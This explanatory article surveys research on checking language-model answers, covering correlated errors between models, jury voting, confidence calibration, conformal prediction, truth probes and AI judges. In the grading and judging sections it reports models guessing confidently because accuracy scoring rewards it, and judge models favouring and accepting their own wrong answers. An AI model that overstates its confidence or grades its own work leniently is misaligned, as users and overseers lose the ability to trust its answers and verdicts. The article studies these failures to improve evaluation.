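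Some of the agreement had little to do with science, because the GPT-4.1 models tended to avoid option D regardless of its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer dropped from 50% to 29%. A few of the questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. Higher agreement still went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but the relationship was weak. Stopping once the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% and left the error rate unchanged.

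A model that answers a question correctly every time can still get it wrong after a small change to the prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Its answers were more stable when it also knew related facts, such as details about the career of the person the question was about. This suggests that asking related questions tests more than repeating the same one.

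### How often do two models accept the same false claim?

A second model seems the obvious remedy, and how much it helps can be calculated. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, with false accept rates p₁ and p₂. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Both accept the claim exactly when E₁E₂ = 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

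P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂)

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). This gives the formula for false agreement in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For false accept rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065.

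| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | none |

A correlation of 0.3 between the models' errors makes false agreement five times as common as it would be if the errors were independent. If the models still accept true claims as often, their joint approval raises the odds that a claim is true only about a fifth as much.

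Calculating ρ normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find a minimum without one. They pair each claim with another so that exactly one of the two is true. One claim might be that 61 is below 72, and the other that it is above. A model that accepts both claims has accepted a falsehood, so if both models do this, they have accepted the same falsehood, whichever claim it is. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

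Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so its answers are consistent. If both models accept only the false claim, no analysis of their verdicts can tell this from agreement on the truth, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the pair would make both models right without changing their answers. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement alone therefore have to add an assumption, usually that the models err independently.

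Gorbett and colleagues tried this on 15 open models, using tests of reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, depending on the test. The contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2–11% was false. This lower bound becomes less useful as models become more consistent, since it is zero for a model that never contradicts itself, however often that model is wrong.

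Choosing two models from different families made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues used truth probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

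### Nine judges, two votes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to independent solvers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not prevent shared mistakes.

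Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the effect of such correlations as a number of votes. The average of k independent errors, each with variance v, has variance v/k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ instead, the variance is

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

To get the same variance from independent judges, one would need only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of them. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Over 1,000 items the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, the thirty samples in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment were worth about 1.1.

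The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, their majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On two similar tests, the majority did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli's answer key came from a vote among 100 people per item, and a third of the items were ones on which those people disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose, which might explain some of the correlation. Even so, a user who wanted to predict the human majority would have gained almost nothing from eight extra judges.

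### When does voting help?

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results. Liu had the open model Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency took the most common answer among the 12. A single-model checker chose the solution it scored highest. The jury method took the most common answer from a group of models made by different companies, each of which solved the problem once without seeing the others' work.

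On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the single-model checker chose a right answer 9 times, self-consistency 11 times and the jury 17 times. The jury's score was the highest possible because none of the 12 solutions was right on the other 13 problems. On 674 olympiad problems, the single-model checker scored 62.2%, self-consistency 65.4% and the jury 72.6%. Part of the gain could come from including stronger models, but juries of different models also beat repeated samples from one model when Liu kept the size and average accuracy the same.

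Yet the errors of Liu's models were strongly correlated too, at 0.47 on average between model families, which is higher than in Kohli's panel. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that fail on the same problem usually give different wrong answers. Two or three models that get it right can then outvote a larger number that get it wrong, which is impossible with yes-or-no questions.

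When every model in the jury gives the same wrong answer, counting votes cannot detect the error. Liu calls the share of questions where this happens the shared-error floor. It equals the chance that all M models are wrong, multiplied by s^M, where s is the chance that a wrong model has fallen for the shared misconception. The value of s is high on questions with few options or popular misconceptions.

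| Test | Unanimous but wrong | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (whole numbers) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, up to ten options) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Liu found that the unanimous errors on GPQA came from shared habits, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. The GPQA figures need some caution, because the jury was right on only 37% of the questions, while Ding found that Sonnet 4.6, one of its members, was right on 63% of a sample from the same test. Something in Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' accuracy.

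Multiple-choice legal questions show the opposite pattern to AIME. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models also differed greatly in ability, with the weakest right on only 57.7%, but their votes counted equally. Liu admits that a jury, too, fails to beat its strongest member when the members' abilities differ greatly.

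The two studies also compared voting with different alternatives. Liu's jury beat a single model that resampled or graded its own work, whereas the Colombian vote lost to the best of 15 models. Manrique and colleagues could identify that model only because they had an answer key. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right on about 75% of the questions. Someone who didn't know which model was best would therefore have been wise to use the vote, unless they had good evidence that one model was much stronger than the rest, in which case they should have used that model.

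Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but that voting can't extract them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 people each picked one of the four options at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

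## Can a model say how likely its answer is to be right?

Someone who has a single answer and no other models to compare it with can still ask the model how sure it is. A reply of "90%" is meaningful if the model is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers it labels 90% are right, about 70% of those it labels 70%, and so on. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong.

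Here are three imaginary models that each answered 1,000 questions and got 600 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 90% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| B | 30% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| C | 95% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A and B are both calibrated, and C is badly overconfident. But A gives the same figure for every answer, so the figure doesn't show which answers to trust. A user of B can accept half of the answers and check the rest.

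The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Within each group of answers with similar stated confidence, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. C scores 0.35, while A and B both score 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish a useless confidence figure from a useful one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that real models can get a deceptively low error in the same way, when their confidence stays close to their average accuracy.

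### Why honest probabilities get the best score

The Brier score, the squared-error measure from the forecasting studies (lower is better), does separate A from B. If a model states a probability q and its real chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it gives its confidence as 70%, 0.25 if it gives 50% and 0.30 if it gives 100%. Using the difference without squaring it would reward exaggeration, because the expected penalty would then be 0.42 for giving 70% and only 0.30 for giving 100%.

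Over all their answers, A gets a Brier score of 0.24, B gets 0.15 and C gets 0.36.

### Where does the figure come from?

Software can read the probability the model gave to its answer, such as the token "B" in a multiple-choice test. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true, and read the probability of the token "True", a method called P(True). Or the model can state its confidence in words, which is all most users see. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

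Token probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and the average score is best when the probabilities match how often each token occurs in that context. Later training to follow instructions often makes calibration worse. Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open models and found that many of the instruction-tuned ones put nearly all their probability on one option, on almost every question. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early and gave it a probability close to 1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out.

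The team also collected 685,000 longer answers to science and mathematics questions. Stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models and a slight one in some reasoning models. Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. This seems to conflict with Ding's results, where GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed but were often wrong. The results may differ because, in multiple-choice tests, Müller's models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. This is probably easier than picking the right option, since most options are wrong.

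Stated confidence looks better in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers with higher stated confidence were clearly more accurate, although the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and they were right 79% of the time. In three models where the team could compare the two, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. But these models reasoned before they answered, and once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

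Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Phi-2 answered science questions with a calibration error of about 0.13 for token probabilities and 0.06 to 0.08 for its own true-or-false verdict. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was about as good as token probabilities in English but worse in African languages, where its error was 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probabilities. A good result in one language may therefore not carry over to another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) probably explains some of these differences, because it shows that the method of measurement can change which kind of confidence does better, even when the answers are the same.

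The most worrying result comes from *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026), which asked four families of open models about real facts, unknowable events and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models had stated more confidence in the right one only 28–36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Uncertainty in the token probabilities identified the right answer 76% of the time, though for invented citations it too favoured wrong answers more often than right ones. A user could do almost as well as the token probabilities by reversing the models' stated confidence. But this would be a mistake on Michael's more ordinary questions, and users may not know which kind of question they have asked.

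Mason and Anand also prove an impossibility result. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should describe the study if it exists and decline if it doesn't, but a model whose output depends only on the question can't do both. The proof is correct, but a trained model's output also depends on its training data. That data would differ between the two cases if the study had left any trace in it, so the result matters most for very obscure facts.

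Leading models have been badly overconfident on hard questions. Scale Labs calculates a similar calibration error from the confidence that models state on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% of them correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly and had an error of 46 points. A model that was right 46% of the time and always claimed to be 96% confident would also have an error of 50 points. Some of the official answers may be wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

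### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame part of this overconfidence on the usual scoring rule for tests, which gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

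Ranking models by accuracy alone can mislead. Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The second, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

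The remedy they propose is to deduct L points for each wrong answer and tell the model so. A guess with probability p of being right then pays only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under equivalent rules. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at the two higher thresholds all four had negative scores, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

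In another test, each model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. When no scoring rule was stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. An accuracy leaderboard counts only right answers, so it would score GPT-5 lower with this method.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful fix, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the guessing. Michael and colleagues suggest another possible cause. People who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

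### Training a model to know when to decline

Developers can also put the Brier score into training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracted the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence, from the first. Under the third, the higher an answer's confidence ranked in its batch, the more it gained if right and lost if wrong.

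| Reward | Calibration error | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Accuracy on the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.56 | 100% | 98% | 45.5% |
| With Brier penalty | 0.05 | 45% | 39% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 89% | 52% | 66.0% |

(The confidence columns cover only questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong.)

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error, but the resulting model closely resembled imaginary model A. In principle the Brier score also rewards distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but here the model mostly learned to lower its stated confidence. On new kinds of questions, its calibration error rose to 0.23, still half that of the model trained only on right and wrong. The ranking reward produced a less calibrated model whose confidence was more useful for choosing answers.

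Luo and colleagues then let the models decline medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on the rest. They chose a confidence cut-off using 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 new ones. The Brier-trained model answered 18 of the new questions (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), while the ranking-trained model answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). These are too few answers to show that one model is more reliable than the other. Each model declined at least 97% of the questions, although it would have got more than half of those right.

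Changing how training starts may improve a model's confidence estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a preparatory method called CalibSFT improved the Brier score of confidence read from token probabilities from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar tests. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the estimates were worse than that baseline before the change and slightly better after it.

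### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to derive a guarantee from a model's confidence, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. With 99 labelled multiple-choice questions and a target error rate of 10%, it works as follows.

1. Give each option a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to it. A high score means that the model would be surprised if that option were right.
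2. Find the score of the right answer to each of the 99 questions, and sort these scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, keep every option with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% to the four options, the procedure keeps the first two. The options it keeps will include the right answer at least 90% of the time.

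The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when sorted with the 99 old scores. It is no higher than the threshold if it lands in one of the first 90 places, and the chance of that is 90/100. Ties can only raise this chance. For n examples and an error target α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but a poor model will usually need larger sets to meet it.

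The same reasoning can be used to remove doubtful claims from a text. Software splits the text into separate claims, and the model gives each one a confidence. To set a threshold, people first check 99 such texts and record the highest confidence the model gave to any false claim in each, or zero if there was none. Suppose the 90th smallest of these figures is 0.75. In a new text, the software then deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.75 or less. If a short biography makes three claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, the software deletes the third. This guarantees that at most one text in ten will still contain a false claim. But if the model is often confident in false claims, the threshold will be so high that the software deletes nearly everything, and even an empty text meets the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

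The 10% is an average over cases like the labelled ones. If four fifths of the questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the overall rate is 90% even when the sets for the remaining, hard questions contain it only half the time. The 10% is also an average over possible collections of 99 examples, and for any particular collection the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three points. There is no guarantee for a new kind of question, because its score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 100 places.

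A conformal guarantee can also limit the less important kind of error. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses questions that the model answers correctly as its labelled examples. A new case gets the value (1 + k)/(1 + n), where k is the number of the n examples that look at least as suspicious as the new case. If 4 of 99 do, the value is 0.05. With enough examples, flagging only cases with very small values limits the share of right answers that are flagged by mistake. It does not limit the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers that get through. Li and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so strictly the guarantee covers answers with enough overlap rather than answers that are right.

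### Can a probe read truth from inside a model?

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A truth probe uses these numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. The simplest kind is built from answers already labeled right or wrong. Researchers average the hidden states for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction w. The probe's score for a new hidden state h is w·h.

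*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such a probe after asking the model whether an answer was correct. The probe scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 81.5% of the time. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the figure fell to 65.0%, apparently because the probe had picked up something about how the model was going to reply, along with its judgment. Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, found the directions in which they differed, and removed those directions from w, which brought the figure back up to 80.2%. This correction needs no labels, although training the probe still does.

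Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels. It writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so one version is true and the other false. It then looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with neither close to one half.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other feature that one version has and the other lacks, such as agreement with popular opinion or with a person quoted in the prompt. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may not find the feature its designers intended. Even if it finds truth, the conditions don't determine which end of the direction means "true".

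Labels identify which end of the probe's scale means "true", but they don't fully answer the objection. If the labels are right, "true" and "what an expert would call true" coincide on every labelled example. The two can differ on a question that experts can't answer, and nobody can then tell which one the probe has found.

### Known answers may be the easy ones

Showing that a model is calibrated requires questions with known answers, and these are probably easier on average than questions nobody has answered. Michael and colleagues measured how difficulty alone affects confidence. They told models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. They took the true probability from US life tables.

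| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |

The models' stated confidence was too low on the easy version and far too high on the hard one, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. A developer who tested only the easy version might raise the model's figures, which would worsen its overconfidence on the hard version. The reasoning models in the study adjusted much better to the difficulty, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. However, a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one, while the wording of an open conjecture may give no clue to its difficulty.

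Waiting for people to settle open questions would supply more labels, but they will probably settle the easier ones first.

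## Can one AI model judge another's answers?

A judge model is a language model that grades a model's output, sometimes its own. It can grade an answer in seconds when people don't have the time or don't know how. It receives the question, the answer, grading instructions and perhaps a reference answer, and returns a verdict. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards during training, so a judge's mistakes can affect the models trained using its verdicts.

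### Whole answers, pairs, steps and samples

The simplest judge marks one whole answer as correct or incorrect, or scores it on a scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early account of the method, warns that such scores can miss subtle differences between answers and may shift if the judge model changes.

Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one. This makes small differences easier to notice, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for 100. The better of two answers can also still be wrong. Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position or its length. A typical prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), includes an instruction to ignore both. A safer precaution against position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a tie if the winner changes.

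A step-level checker grades every step of a solution. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 steps that people had labelled. For each of a set of competition problems, they used it to choose one of 1,860 solutions. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a checker trained on whole solutions. Such checkers are less reliable on long solutions, though. If a checker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step, it will reject at least one step in 64% of valid 50-step proofs. It can also overlook a missing case, because it grades only the steps that the proof includes.

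Choosing the best of many samples, as Lightman's team did, is hardest when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, a judge with a false accept rate of 5% will pass about five wrong answers for every right one. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, had a small Llama model answer each question in a version of the GPQA science test 100 times. At least one answer was right for 95.2% of the questions, but taking the answer with the highest average score from a panel of judges gave a right answer for only 37.8%. (As with the Colombian law questions, random guessing alone could produce a figure as high as 95.2%.)

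### When the judge has to solve the problem

Judging is easier than solving when the answer contains something the judge can check. For example, a model might output n = 40 as a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Finding that number takes some searching, but the judge only has to verify that 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41².

Checking a bare yes-or-no answer is the same task as answering the question. A single number is nearly as hard to check. The judging model can rule out impossible values, but otherwise it has to work out the number itself or guess from how plausible the answer looks.

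In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, each taking about an hour to write and verify. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, collected 1,200 answers from six models, and had people mark each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

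The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the human verdicts when grading single answers. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
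| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Without a human reference, both judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. With a reference, GPT-4o agreed with people even more on those questions than on questions it could answer, so it could clearly compare two answers but had lacked a correct one to compare with. These models are old, and newer ones can answer far more questions. But a judge that grades an answer to an open problem has no reference and probably can't solve the problem either, and those are the conditions under which the judges in the table did worst.

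Reference answers can also be wrong. Of the 40 questions that Krumdick and colleagues took from the existing test, 15 had an AI-written reference that was incorrect or used invalid reasoning. Judges given a deliberately altered reference rejected many correct answers, and the team found that a slightly wrong reference can be worse than giving the judge no reference.

An incomplete reference causes the same kind of error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looks at 26 answers that were wrong according to the reference labels but that people judged factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, grading against references accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones. Therefore, although a match with a good reference is strong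 evidence that an answer is correct, a mismatch is weaker evidence of an error than it seems.

### Do models prefer their own work?

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are the best ones, so showing bias requires knowing which answers are correct. Krumdick and colleagues knew which answers were right, and found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written itself. One would expect this if the judge solves the problem again, makes the same mistake and accepts the answer because the two match.

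Part of a judge's preference for its own answers may be a preference for familiar text in general, according to work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). If so, using a judge from another company will not always remove it. A more capable judge will not always remove it either, since a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, covered in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

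### Grading written proofs

A written proof gives a judge much more to inspect than a bare answer does, but early AI judges still graded proofs poorly. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade AI-written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and then tried two AI models as graders. The AI graders gave points for unjustified reasoning, and their scores were up to 20 times as high as the experts'.

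On open problems, the clearest evidence comes from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. Of the answers to Erdős problems that its built-in checker passed and mathematicians could assess, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed. Calculating the checker's false accept rate, the share of flawed answers that it passed, would also require a count of the flawed answers it rejected. The checker may even have been fairly good. If 5% of all the answers it checked were correct and it passed all of those, a false accept rate of only 11% would produce this result.

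Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that as models write more sophisticated answers, evaluating them takes stronger judges. A subtle gap in a research proof is harder to notice than a slip in a school exercise, so a judge's record on exercises may overstate how well it can check research proofs.

### How accurate is a judge when nobody has the answers?

One way to test a judge is to have it grade answers whose correct grade is obvious. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law cases, gives its judges three of these controls for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the second control a high grade is presumably grading style. Grading all three correctly is only weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because real wrong answers are usually much closer to being right.

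Running the judge several times doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with people's verdicts.

With three judges one can do better, by working out the accuracy of each from how often they agree. Suppose they grade the same yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and each judge is equally accurate on both halves. Write the right answer to a question as y = 1 for "yes" and y = −1 for "no", and write judge i's verdict vᵢ in the same way. The product vᵢy is 1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

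aᵢ = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Nobody can observe this average without knowing y. But y² = 1, so for two judges

v₁v₂ = (v₁y)(v₂y)

If the judges' errors are independent, the average of the right-hand side is a₁a₂. The left-hand side doesn't contain y, so we can calculate its average by subtracting the share of questions on which the two judges disagree from the share on which they agree.

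Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

a₁a₂ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48

a₁a₃ = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32

a₂a₃ = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8. Then a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, so the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

Two judges would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 also fits accuracies of 100% and 74%. Even with three, one has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance, because judges that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often as judges that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

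The judges' accuracies also determine how much weight each vote should get. Suppose judge 1 accepts an answer and the other two reject it. Judge 1's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. The other two judges' accuracies give odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 that it is wrong, which multiply to about 9.3 to 1. These nearly cancel judge 1's odds, so the majority verdict is right only 51% of the time.

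The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It handles more categories, and observers who make some kinds of error more often than others:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates as if those answers were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to the better observers.
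4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Both methods need the errors to be independent once the right answer is fixed, and with AI judges they rarely are. If three judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of nine, every pair would agree on about 74% of the questions. The three-judge method would then put their accuracy at 85%, because it treats every shared mistake as evidence that both judges were right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on a set of health questions where one judge had erred, three others gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent.

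### FUSE

FUSE tries to make the three-judge idea work despite this problem. It uses many judges, and first turns each one's scores into yes-or-no verdicts by choosing a pass mark. It chooses the pass marks using a test for dependence that needs no answer key. For any three judges, the test divides the covariance of all three verdicts by the covariance of the first two. If the judges' errors are independent, this ratio depends only on the third judge, so it should be the same whichever two judges come first. FUSE looks for pass marks that make these ratios as equal as possible.

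It then estimates each judge's error rates from the agreements and uses those rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. It doesn't require half the answers to be right, because it also estimates the share of right answers from the three-way covariances. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the judges' original scores to these probabilities and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

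Lee and colleagues compared it with Weaver and logistic regression, two methods that use the true labels for 5% of the questions to learn how to combine judges. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer.

| Questions, and the model that answered them | Random choice | Highest average score | FUSE (no labels) | Weaver | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
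| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 35.9% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 60.2% |

It is impressive to match methods that have labels, but on the hardest test every method stayed within about two points of a random choice, even though the team had kept only questions with a single right answer. The olympiad problems test only final answers, so the last row doesn't show how well the methods grade proofs.

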